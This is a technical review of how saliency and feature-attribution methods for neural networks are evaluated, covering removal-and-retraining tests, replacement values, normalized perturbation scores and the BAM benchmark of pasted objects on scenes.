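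Images have no obviously neutral replacement value. Gevaert and colleagues considered replacing pixels with the average colour, random noise or a blurred version of the image. The average colour leaves pixels that already had that colour unchanged. Noise destroys more information but fills the image with unnatural speckle, while blurring looks more natural but may leave the information in place. Picard and colleagues measured this trade-off by recording how far each replacement lowered the network's outputs and how far it moved the image from familiar ones, based on the network's internal activations. None of the existing replacements they tried did well on both measures.

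Other settings matter too:

- The unit of removal can be a pixel or a larger segment. A method that finds a few pixels with a large effect may do well on pixels and badly on segments.
- The share removed determines which part of the ranking counts. Gevaert and colleagues stop at 15 per cent of the pixels to keep the image recognizable, so deletion in their version says nothing about the order of the rest.
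- The recorded output can be the raw class score (the logit), the probability calculated from all the logits, or whether the predicted class changes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes words from a language model's input in steps of 5 per cent and records how often the prediction flips.

A feature can seem important when the metric uses logits but irrelevant when it uses probabilities. Suppose a classifier has two classes with logits of 5 and 1, and removing a feature changes them to 3 and −1. The logit for the predicted class drops by 2, but the probability of that class stays at 98 per cent because it depends only on the difference between the logits.

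### Unfamiliar inputs

Gevaert and colleagues warn that replacing pixels can create out-of-distribution inputs. A photograph with many grey patches is unlike anything in the training set, and the patches' edges and shapes may raise the network's score for some class. Picard and colleagues found that the network often predicted a class with high confidence even when the whole image consisted of replacement values.

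Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A network's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent on the intact photographs to 0.5 per cent on the altered ones. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed, and most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar input.

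Most users of attributions want to know what a feature contributed to the original output, and the network's collapse on images with greyed-out regions provides little evidence of this. The collapse does show how the model responds to such images, so out-of-distribution inputs are not a problem for an evaluator who wants to know what happens when someone paints over part of an image.

The damage from removing pixels apparently depends on their pattern as well as their number. If only the number mattered, every method would face the same kind of damage, and the ranking of methods could be correct even if all the scores were too low. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) masked ImageNet pixels in order of attribution and found that the output of a VGG-16 network fell faster with a random ranking than with Grad-CAM. Since a random ranking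 contains no information about the network, the most likely reason is that scattered holes disrupt the network more than one compact hole does. Methods whose top pixels are scattered would then have an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

### Removing and retraining

If the altered images are a problem because they are unfamiliar to the network, the evaluator can retrain on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) does this with a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). The evaluator computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images. A larger loss of accuracy indicates a better attribution.

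Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes), and trained five networks for each condition to average out random variation. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking on every dataset and at every level of removal, and they did no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad also did worse than random. Its variants SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy estimates before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random.

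These results damaged the reputation of some popular methods, but it is less clear what they show about faithfulness. ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the one that the attributions explain. For the classifier that recognizes horses by a watermark, a faithful attribution leads ROAR to remove the watermark from every training image. The new network learns to recognize the horse itself and stays accurate, so the faithful attribution gets a bad score. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison because, they argue, it measures which features are informative in the data, while attribution methods are meant to find the features that a particular model uses.

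Hooker and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the original model did not use those pixels or other pixels contain the same information. But the watermark case fits neither explanation well, because the original model depended completely on the watermark, and the horse could replace it only for a network that had learned to use the horse.

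Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration on artificial data has a similar weakness. They generated examples with 16 features that all contained shared random noise, but only four also contained the signal that determined the label. To test the worst possible ranking, they removed the twelve features without signal first. A simple linear model soon lost accuracy without retraining, but with retraining it lost none until all twelve were gone, which they take as evidence that retraining evaluates the ranking correctly. Yet the twelve features were useful to the original model, because subtracting a feature that contains only noise from one that contains signal plus the same noise recovers the signal. The ranking is therefore not the worst possible description of what the model does, even though it is the worst possible for locating the signal.

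Retraining also creates a problem that the original test did not have. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) point out that the new network can learn from the shape of the removed regions. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution highlights the object, so the evaluator covers it, but the new network can still use the position of the covered area to answer correctly. Its accuracy stays high, which makes the good attribution appear useless.

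Rong and colleagues describe this with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A tells one about B. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines the new network's accuracy. On the right, the first term is the information in the remaining pixels, which the evaluator wants to measure, and the second is the information in the mask. The last term is the information the mask would add to what the altered image already provides. If every hole has the same flat colour, the mask can be recovered from the image, so this term is zero and the mask's information counts in full.

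In practice, the masks leaked a lot of information about the class. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified almost 80 per cent of the images correctly when the masks came from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, compared with 85 per cent for a network given the full photographs. This may help explain why random rankings did so well in ROAR, because a random mask contains no information about the class.

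The smoothness of an attribution map affects its ROAR score too. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also ran ROAR on CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation did slightly better than a method called InputIBA, but smoothing InputIBA's maps nearly closed the gap. Neighbouring pixels have similar values, so a retrained network can recover a missing pixel from its neighbours unless the evaluator removes those as well. A method with smooth maps therefore has an advantage even if a finer-grained method describes the original network more accurately.

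### Redundant features

Better replacement values would not help with Yang and Kim's objection that the important features need not be unique. Consider max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) again, with a third feature x₃ that the function ignores and a replacement value of 0. Removing any single feature leaves the output at 1, so a test that removes features one at a time can't distinguish x₁ from x₃. Removing them cumulatively helps only in part:

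| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Average (low is good) | Outputs during insertion | Average (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 0, 1, 1 | 2/3 |

Deletion gives the same poor score to a ranking that starts with x₁, which is enough to produce the output on its own, and one that starts with the irrelevant x₃. Insertion distinguishes these two rankings, but it gives a perfect score to a ranking that places x₂ below the irrelevant feature. Sensitivity-n fares worse because no list of scores can meet both of its requirements here, as Edin and colleagues show using the equivalent case of a logical OR. For sets of one feature, it requires x₁ and x₂ to each have a score of zero, because removing either changes nothing, and for sets of two, it requires their scores to add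 up to 1.

Redundancy is common in images. ROAR's new networks reached 63.53 per cent accuracy with a random tenth of the pixels, which would be unlikely if each pixel contained information found nowhere else. Hooker and colleagues recognize that accuracy may not fall until the evaluator has removed a complete set of redundant features, so they measure it at several levels of removal, hoping to see a sudden drop. This works if the attribution ranks the whole set highly. If it ranks one sufficient group of pixels at the top and an equally good group at the bottom, accuracy doesn't drop until the evaluator reaches the second group, which is too late to help assess the ranking.

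One response is to score attributions on more than one property. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang et al., 2024) separates soundness, the degree to which the highlighted features are truly predictive, from completeness, the degree to which the attribution reveals all the predictive features. (Integrated Gradients uses "completeness" in a different sense.) By these definitions, an explanation of max that highlights only x₁ is sound but incomplete. The distinction helps explain why deletion and insertion disagree, although someone still has to decide which property matters more.

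### Better ways of taking features away

Rong and colleagues tried to solve both the unfamiliarity and leakage problems by making the removed pixels hard to detect. Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four directly beside, above and below it and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their values depend on each other, so the evaluator solves their equations as one system. Adding a little random noise makes the pattern harder for a network to detect.

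When the evaluator filled removed pixels in CIFAR-10 images with a flat colour, the ranking of eight attribution methods from removing the most important pixels first was almost unrelated to the ranking from removing the least important first (a rank correlation of −0.01 after retraining). With ROAD's filling, the correlation rose to 0.61, and SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients moved from last to first among closely related methods in the most-important-first test, which casts doubt on that method's poor result in ROAR.

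Retraining also stopped making much difference to the rankings. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 for one order of removal and from 0.09 to 0.94 for the other. An evaluator can therefore skip retraining and test the original network, which answers the complaint about explaining one model and testing another. Skipping it also removes most of the computing time that Yang and Kim objected to, since evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903.

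ROAD assumes that neighbouring pixels are a good substitute for the removed ones. This is reasonable for scattered holes in photographs, but if the evaluator removes a patch of fur surrounded by fur, the replacement will look much like fur, so little information is lost. A column in a loan application has no neighbours in this sense. Agreement between two orders of removal also doesn't prove that either is correct. Rong and colleagues suggest that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since one attribution method might be better at finding important pixels and another at finding irrelevant ones.

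Transformers, the networks behind most current language models and many image classifiers, allow a more direct kind of removal. They divide an image into patches and combine information from the patches through a step called attention, and the evaluator can block a patch at that step instead of painting over it. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared this attention masking with three fixed replacement values on a network that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed 5 per cent of the patches at a time. These are some of the deletion scores, where low is good:

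| Ranking | Black | White | Image's lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the methods are almost indistinguishable from a random ranking, and HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, is slightly worse than random. Every method is clearly better than random when attention masking is used instead. The ranking of methods changes only slightly with the replacement in these figures, although Poolpol and colleagues emphasize that dependence. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines gradients with attention, are always the best two, and their scores are too close to show which is better. The table is stronger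 evidence that a poor replacement can hide real differences between methods, but it comes from a single network with an accuracy of 57 per cent. Attention masking also works only with transformers, and a transformer trained only on complete scans may still respond oddly when most of the patches are missing.

Picard and colleagues instead computed a replacement image for each network. They searched for an image that leaves the features in the network's second-to-last layer at zero, so the final layer has no evidence for any class. This improved the balance between removing information and keeping images familiar, but did not eliminate the trade-off. It also makes the test depend on the network, because two networks get different replacement images for the same photograph.

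### Teaching the model to handle missing features

Another way to make altered inputs familiar to the network is to train it on inputs with features removed at random. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the original model on such inputs, removing a random share of the features up to a limit β. Because the removal doesn't depend on any attribution, the pattern of missing features can't reveal the class during training, and the same fine-tuned model can be used to test every attribution method.

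The limit also applies during the evaluation. The evaluator selects the s highest-ranked features but removes only a random portion of them, never more than β times the size of the whole input. The model therefore doesn't meet larger holes than it met in training. The score is the average drop in accuracy:

F-Fidelity⁺ = share correct on intact inputs − share correct after partial removal of the top s features

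A second score does the same with the features outside the top s, and there a small drop is good.

To test the metric on attributions whose correct order they knew, Zheng and colleagues took an attribution they assumed to be good and added increasing amounts of noise, so that each version should be worse than the last. The table gives the rank correlation between this order and each metric's scores when the evaluator removes important features first. A correlation of −1 means the metric orders the versions perfectly, and +1 means it orders them completely backwards.

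| Dataset and starting attribution | Plain removal | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR gave Grad-CAM maps better scores the noisier they were. Smooth maps probably score worse because of the mask leak, since a compact hole shows where the object was and noise breaks the hole up. On two text datasets, though, plain removal did almost as well as F-Fidelity, so the extra training may not be worthwhile for text.

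The test assumes that the starting attribution was good. If Grad-CAM explained the network poorly, adding noise would not make the explanation much worse, and the supposedly correct order would mean little. F-Fidelity also still evaluates a modified model. Continued training on inputs with random parts removed should change a network less than training from scratch without the features it relies on most, but the network may still learn to use evidence it previously ignored. In the watermark case, it may start to use the horse because the watermark is often missing.

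*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this gap by training the language model RoBERTa to handle masked words during fine-tuning, so that people use, explain and test the same model. Performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets. This is the most complete answer to the retraining objection, but only people who control the model's training can use it, which excludes an auditor who receives a finished model.

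### Comparing scores between models

Even if removal works perfectly, the same score can mean different things for different models. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear functions of four features:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

f₁ and f₂ both output 1 when every feature is 1, and for both the correct attributions are the weights. Removing the features of f₁ one at a time in the correct order lowers the output by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average to a comprehensiveness of 0.75. For f₂ the totals are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average to 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, and f₂ gets the better score only because it depends mostly on one feature.

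Their remedy is to compare each score with the lowest and highest that any ranking could achieve for that model and input. AOPC, short for area over the perturbation curve, is the average drop in output that comprehensiveness and sufficiency both use. The normalized version is

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible AOPC) / (highest possible AOPC − lowest possible AOPC)

With this formula, the correct ranking gets a comprehensiveness of 1 for both functions. The limits also varied widely between real language models. On short restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the highest possible score was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared raw scores between models.

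Normalization mattered much less for comparing attribution methods on one model than for comparing models. On five datasets of longer texts, the rank correlation between raw and normalized comprehensiveness was 0.81 to 0.99 when ranking methods, but 0.25 to 0.93 when ranking models. Someone choosing a method for a given model can therefore usually skip normalization, which takes considerable computation. Finding the exact limits means trying all d! orders, so Edin and colleagues use a search that keeps only the most promising partial orders at each step. When the search kept five, a text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) took about ten minutes. On one dataset of news articles, they had to keep 1,000.

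The normalized score still depends on the replacement value, because both limits are computed from inputs that contain it. If one removal order reaches the highest score by producing inputs that confuse the model, every other order is measured against that score.

Some researchers now search for the feature order that scores best on a removal test and use that order as an attribution. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimizes attributions directly for the insertion score minus the deletion score. This is sensible if importance simply means the effect of replacing features in a certain way, but then a removal test with the same replacement only checks how well the search worked. If importance means something more, a high score may show only that the attribution suits the test. Even after optimization, the scores are sensitive to how features are replaced, so the paper evaluates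 its attributions with two kinds of replacement.

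## Yang and Kim's benchmark of known relative importance

Removal tests estimate how much a feature matters to a network by altering the input and measuring how the output changes. Yang and Kim instead used training to control how much their networks depended on certain features. An object in a photograph matters a great deal to one of their networks and very little to another, so a good attribution method should score it higher for the first. They focused mainly on false positive explanations, which score a feature as more important than it is to the model, such as a heatmap that highlights a dog only because the dog stands out.

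### Objects pasted onto scenes

Yang and Kim cut objects out of MSCOCO, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects, and pasted them onto photographs from MiniPlaces, a collection of labelled scenes. They combined each of ten kinds of object, such as dogs, with each of ten kinds of scene, such as bamboo forests, to make 100,000 images. Each object is between a third and half the size of the scene and sits at a random position. The accompanying software release, *BAM*, divides the images into 90,000 for training and 10,000 for validation. Because Yang and Kim pasted the objects themselves, they know exactly which pixels belong to each one.

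Every image has an object label, such as "dog", and a scene label, such as "bamboo forest". The object model learned to predict the object label, and the scene model learned to predict the scene label. Both are versions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and started from weights learned on ImageNet. They trained on the same images and differed only in the labels. The object model needs the dog to predict its label, but dogs are equally common in all ten scenes, so a dog's presence doesn't help the scene model identify the scene.

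Networks don't always learn what their designers intend, so Yang and Kim tested both models on images missing either the object or the scene. They removed the scene by filling the background with grey, and the object by using the original scene photograph.

| Test images | Object model, % correct | Scene model, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Object on scene | 91.1 | 94.0 |
| Object on grey | 93.1 | 9.8 |
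| Scene without object | 9.7 | 93.6 |

Guessing among ten classes would be right about 10 per cent of the time. The scene model therefore gets no useful information from the object alone, and it is almost as accurate without the object as with it. Likewise, the object model gets no useful information from the scenery alone and is almost as accurate without it.

### From ground truth to relative importance

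In the first version of the paper, Yang and Kim called the benchmark BIM, for Benchmark Interpretability Methods, and put "ground truth" in the title. They reasoned that a feature found equally in every class can't help tell the classes apart. They called such a feature unimportant, meaning that removing it doesn't significantly change the predictions, and expected a good method to give it a score near zero.

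The accuracy figures don't quite support such a strong claim. The object model improved by two points when its backgrounds turned grey, so the backgrounds must have been misleading it on some images. The scene model's overall accuracy barely changed when the objects were removed, but about 1.7 per cent of its correct predictions became wrong. An object can also influence the scene model without changing any prediction, for example by covering a useful part of the scene or slightly lowering the correct class's score.

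Yang and Kim looked for such hidden influence by measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's outputs on each image with and without the irrelevant feature. This divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Among images classified correctly both with and without the feature, the median divergence was below one ten-millionth for each model. This is good evidence that the typical influence is small, but the median doesn't show how large the influence is in the half of the images above it. Removal tests also show that logits can change when probabilities barely do, and the attribution methods here explain logits.

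The revised version calls the benchmark BAM, for Benchmarking Attribution Methods, and its title refers to "relative feature importance". The benchmark assumes only that the object matters more to the object model than to the scene model, without specifying how much it matters to either. The complications above don't undermine this assumption, because removing the object lowers the object model's accuracy by more than 80 points and the scene model's by less than half a point, and no plausible amount of hidden influence would reverse that order. However, an evaluator can no longer say what the correct score for the object is, only which of two scores should be higher.

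### The three metrics

All three metrics start from the average attribution of a region. If R is the set of pixels that belong to the object and |R| is their number, then for a model f and an image x

g(f, x) = (1/|R|) Σ φᵢ(f, x), summed over the pixels i in R

Yang and Kim count only positive scores in this average because they are looking for features that a method wrongly marks as evidence for the prediction. They also use only images that the network classifies correctly, so that the network's mistakes don't count against the explanation.

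**Model contrast score.** This metric compares the same object in two models. G(f) stands for the average of g(f, x) over many images:

MCS = G(object model) − G(scene model)

A higher contrast is better. In an invented example, a method scores the four pixels of an object at 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 for the object model, an average of 0.7, and at 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 for the scene model, an average of 0.1. The contrast is the difference, 0.6. An edge detector would get zero because it would give the same map for both models. A method that scored every pixel as zero would also get zero, although it would look perfect if the evaluator checked only that the scene model's map gave the object a low score. Yang and Kim describe the comparison as a harder version of the test that randomizes a network's weights, since both networks have learned something and differ only in what they use.

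**Input dependence rate.** The second metric stays with the scene model and compares two images. One contains the object, and the other shows the original scenery in the same place:

IDR = share of images where g(scene model, with object) < g(scene model, without object)

The scenery should matter more to this model than the object that covers it, so the region's attribution should be lower when the object is there. In another invented example, the region scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 in four images with the object, and 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 in the same images without it. The object lowers the attribution in the first three images, so the rate is 75 per cent. Yang and Kim treat the remaining 25 per cent as false positives.

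**Input independence rate.** The third metric asks whether an explanation stays the same when the image changes in a way that makes no difference to the network. The evaluator looks for a visible patch δ that leaves the outputs almost unchanged, by minimizing

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² − η‖δ‖² + R(δ)

Here f(x) is the full list of logits. The first term keeps them close to their original values, and the second, weighted by a small constant η, rewards a patch for altering the image a lot. The last term keeps the pixel values valid and confines the changes to the chosen region. The search starts from a picture of a dog, so the finished patch still looks like one. Then

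IIR = share of images where |g(f, x + δ) − g(f, x)| / g(f, x) < t

with the threshold t set at 10 per cent. If a region's average attribution went from 0.20 to 0.21 in one invented image and from 0.20 to 0.30 in another, the changes would be 5 and 50 per cent. The first image passes, the second fails, and the rate is 50 per cent.

A method needs to do well on more than one of these metrics. A program that highlighted the same pixels equally in every image would get a perfect input independence rate, because its maps never change, but would score zero on the other two.

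### How the methods did

Grad-CAM and TCAV, which scores a named concept rather than individual pixels, had the highest contrast scores over 10,000 images. Most of the other methods also gave the object less attribution in the scene model than in the object model, but the difference was smaller. Changing the size and position of the objects barely affected the scores.

Grad-CAM and the plain gradient made the fewest mistakes on the input dependence rate. On the input independence rate, most of the other methods changed the region's attribution by more than 10 per cent in over 80 per cent of cases, but these two did not. Neither test applies to TCAV, because it explains a class and not a single image. Each rate comes from 100 images, so a measured rate of 80 per cent could easily be eight points off. Small differences between methods therefore mean little, but the gap between the two best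 methods and the rest is more convincing.

Guided backpropagation highlighted the harmless dog patch especially strongly, which fits its tendency to trace edges. Yang and Kim suggest that gradient times input and Integrated Gradients react to the patch because both multiply by pixel values, so they question the common practice of multiplying explanations by the image.

*Feature salience* (2026) supports this suspicion with a different experiment. Adding a watermark to images raised the relative importance that most methods assigned to the watermark region. When the researchers inverted the colour encoding, so that watermarks had low pixel values instead of high ones, adding a watermark lowered the region's relative importance. A feature's usefulness for the task and its absence during training also had some effect on its importance, but its salience in the image was the main influence.

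### Ten models and a missing gradient of importance

The two models in the contrast test are extreme cases, so Yang and Kim trained ten more scene models to create intermediate ones. In the first, only one of the ten scene classes contained a dog, so the dog was a strong indicator of that class. In the second, two classes contained a dog, and so on up to all ten. As more classes share the dog, it becomes less useful for identifying the scene, and a good method should give it steadily less importance.

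The researchers checked this by removing the dog from test images of bamboo forest, a class whose training images all contained one, and measuring how much accuracy fell. The figures below are for five of the ten models.

| Share of scene classes with a dog | 10% | 20% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the dog, % | 97 | 98 | 95 | 92 | 95 |
| Accuracy without the dog, % | 78 | 77 | 81 | 93 | 93 |
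| Points lost | 19 | 21 | 14 | −1 | 2 |

The loss is roughly 14 to 21 points for every model up to 60 per cent, and about zero from 70 per cent on. This looks much more like a single step than the trend of decreasing importance that Yang and Kim describe. Each level has only one trained network, so it is hard to tell whether the step would fall in the same place if the networks were retrained.

This matters because they then grade the methods by how closely their attributions follow the loss. For each method, they calculate the contrast between each model and the tenth, and the Pearson correlation between those contrasts and the points lost. TCAV has the highest correlation, with Grad-CAM close behind.

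With such a pattern, the correlation mainly measures whether a method separates the first six models from the last four. If the loss were exactly 20 points for the first six and zero for the rest, a method whose attribution to the dog fell in ten equal steps, as the construction suggests it should, would have a correlation of 0.85. A hypothetical method that gave the dog 0.50, 0.52, 0.54, 0.56, 0.58 and 0.60 in the first six models and 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16 in the last four would have a correlation of 0.99, even though within each group it rates the dog as more important the more common it is. A high correlation is still evidence that a method can tell when the dog is useful and when it is not, but it is weak evidence that the method can detect finer differences, which was the point of training ten models.

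Measuring the loss of accuracy is also a removal test. It is better than most because real scenery replaces the dog, so the image looks natural. But none of these ten models was trained on images of a bamboo forest without a dog, so part of the loss may occur because the combination was new.

Other results also give reason for caution about TCAV. A random concept should score about the same in any two models, but the contrast for random concepts in Yang and Kim's test was −0.3. They also averaged TCAV over the network layers that passed a significance test, but the score can vary greatly between layers. *Best of both worlds* (2021) reused their benchmark and also applied the contrast score to a dataset called BARS, with orientation and colour as the concepts. TCAV's median contrast was 0 at some layers and close to 1 at others, and the 95 per cent interval ran from 0 to 1 for five of the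 six combinations of concept and layer. TCAV counts how often a small step toward the concept raises the class score, not by how much, which probably makes such jumps more likely. A variant tested alongside it gave medians between 0.33 and 0.56, with much narrower intervals.

### What the two rates take for granted

The accuracy checks establish relative importance on average, over thousands of images, but the input dependence rate applies it to each image separately. For example, a scene model might recognize a bamboo forest by the stems on the left of an image, so that neither the bare ground on the right nor a dog pasted over it matters to the prediction. A perfect method would score that region zero both with and without the dog, and the metric would record a false positive because the score with the dog is not lower. A method that scored the region 0.90 with the dog and 0.91 without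 it would pass, even though it presents the dog as highly important. The rate can still reveal a method that regularly scores conspicuous objects higher than the scenery behind them, but a failure on a single image is not necessarily a mistake by the method.

Features that count against a class cause another difficulty. If a pasted dog lowers the scene model's score for "bamboo forest", a faithful method with signed scores should give the dog's pixels negative scores, which the average used here counts as zero. A method that reports only the size of each influence gives the same pixels positive scores, so it appears to be wrong. But the dog did influence the output, and someone who wants to find everything that affects the model might prefer the second method's map.

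Discarding negative scores can cause larger errors in the input independence rate. Suppose the model is the linear function f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ − x₂ and both features belong to the patched region. Changing the input from (1, 1) to (2, 3) leaves the output at 1. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and Shapley values with the same baseline all give scores of (2, −1) before the change and (4, −3) after it.

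| Way of averaging the region | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Positive scores only | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| Positive part of the plain gradient | 1 | 1 | none |

The scores account exactly for what the function does, but these methods fail the test badly when only positive scores are counted. The plain gradient passes because it is (2, −1) at every input. Some of the poor results for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients may therefore come from the way the metric adds up the scores. This doesn't explain why guided backpropagation highlights the dog so strongly, because that method doesn't multiply by pixel values.

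Yang and Kim justify the test similarly, describing the patch as a movement at right angles to the gradient, which they treat as fixed because the model is fixed. This holds exactly for a linear function, where the gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network, however, the gradient varies with the input, so the patch can change how the network responds to the region even if it hardly changes the output.

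On at least one reading of the scores, the explanation for max(x₁, x₂) should sometimes change even when the output does not. With a replacement value of 0, consider the inputs (0.5, 1) and (1, 1), which both give an output of 1. At (0.5, 1), restoring x₁ adds 0.5 if it is restored first and nothing if it is restored second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. At (1, 1), its Shapley value is 0.5. The attribution doubles for a good reason, because x₁ can now produce the whole output on its own and previously could not. The input independence rate would count this change as a failure. Similarly, a patch might add evidence that would matter if the rest of the scene were hidden.

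There is still a strong practical argument for the metric. Someone who adds a dog to a photograph, sees no change in the output and then finds the dog brightly highlighted will probably conclude that the network is using the dog. If people read the map as showing what affected this output, it has misled them. The metric suits that use of attributions, but an evaluator who wants to know which features would have been sufficient for the output needs a different one.

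The formula also counts changes in both directions. An image fails if the patch lowers the region's attribution by 11 per cent, although Yang and Kim describe failures as cases where a method wrongly identifies the dog as important. Because the change is measured relative to the original value, an image can fail over a small difference when that value is low. For example, a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 fails, while a larger rise from 0.50 to 0.54 passes.

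Yang and Kim chose the 10 per cent threshold by eye, but the ranking of the methods stayed roughly the same when they calculated the average relative change without a threshold. A different threshold would change the figure of 80 per cent more than the ranking.

### Using the benchmark on other data

Gevaert and colleagues left these metrics out of their comparison of attribution methods because the metrics are "tied to a specific dataset" and an evaluator can't calculate them for an arbitrary model. This is correct for the input dependence rate and the model contrast score, which both need images in which the object's position is known and a model trained so that the object's relative importance is known too. Other researchers can build such data and reuse the formulas, as *Best of both worlds* did with BARS, but their results describe the models they trained for this purpose. A hospital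 choosing a method for its existing classifier would have to assume that the classifier behaves like those models.

The objection doesn't apply to the input independence rate. An evaluator can search for a harmless patch for any network whose gradients are available, and the patch itself defines the region, so nobody has to annotate anything. Yang and Kim say the metric works without their dataset, although the released software applies it to 100 photographs of bamboo forest and a model trained on scenes without pasted objects. The metric works best for images, where a patch can resemble something people recognize, such as a dog. A table of loan applications has no obvious equivalent.

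Ten objects and ten scenes are also a narrow basis for recommending a method. In *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) extended the benchmark, starting from all 80 kinds of object in MSCOCO and all 100 kinds of scene in MiniPlaces. Many of the objects were unrecognizable fragments, so the researchers kept only those that an object detector identified with more than 50 per cent confidence. They used the same detector to discard scene images that already contained an object. A dog already in the background, for example, would blur the distinction between object and scene. This left 53 kinds of object, all 100 kinds of scene and about 2.6 million training images.

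Li and colleagues then trained object and scene models with two architectures, ResNet-50 and the older VGG-16. They tested five methods that work backwards through the network, because methods that need many altered copies of each image would have taken too long on nearly 380,000 validation images. One was contrastive excitation backpropagation (CEBP), which passes the class score back through the positive connections and subtracts a second map made for a virtual "not this class" output.

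They also changed the measure of contrast. Grad-CAM tends to give higher scores than the other methods even after normalization, so it can show a larger difference between two models without distinguishing them more clearly. On ResNet-50, its average attribution to the object was 0.754 for the object model and 0.261 for the scene model, a ratio of 2.9. The plain gradient gave 0.090 and 0.019, a ratio of 4.7. This tendency toward higher scores may have helped Grad-CAM in Yang and Kim's original comparison. The new measure, the model contrast ratio, expresses the object's attribution as a proportion of the whole map and then takes the difference between the models.

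The last two columns of the table give the share of images in which the scene model's map scored the region higher with the object than without it. This share is 100 per cent minus the input dependence rate, so lower is better, and random maps would score 50 per cent.

| Method | Contrast score, ResNet-50 | Contrast score, VGG-16 | Contrast ratio, ResNet-50 | Contrast ratio, VGG-16 | False positives, ResNet-50 | False positives, VGG-16 |
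|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.310 | 0.666 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.024 | 0.051 | 0.301 | 0.630 | 20.1% | 2.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.046 | 0.048 | 0.285 | 0.633 | 11.2% | 12.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.320 | 0.205 | 0.693 | 9.0% | 19.6% |
| CEBP | 0.268 | 0.231 | 0.653 | 0.774 | 20.3% | 28.3% |

Grad-CAM has the best contrast score on both networks, as in the original benchmark, but the worst contrast ratio on ResNet-50. Li and colleagues attribute this to its coarse maps. On ResNet-50 it works from a 7 by 7 grid, and much of the attribution spills over the object's edges. On VGG-16, where the grid is 14 by 14, Grad-CAM has the second-best contrast ratio. The contrast ratio therefore corrects for the scale of the scores but also penalizes low resolution, which may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the network used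 the dog.

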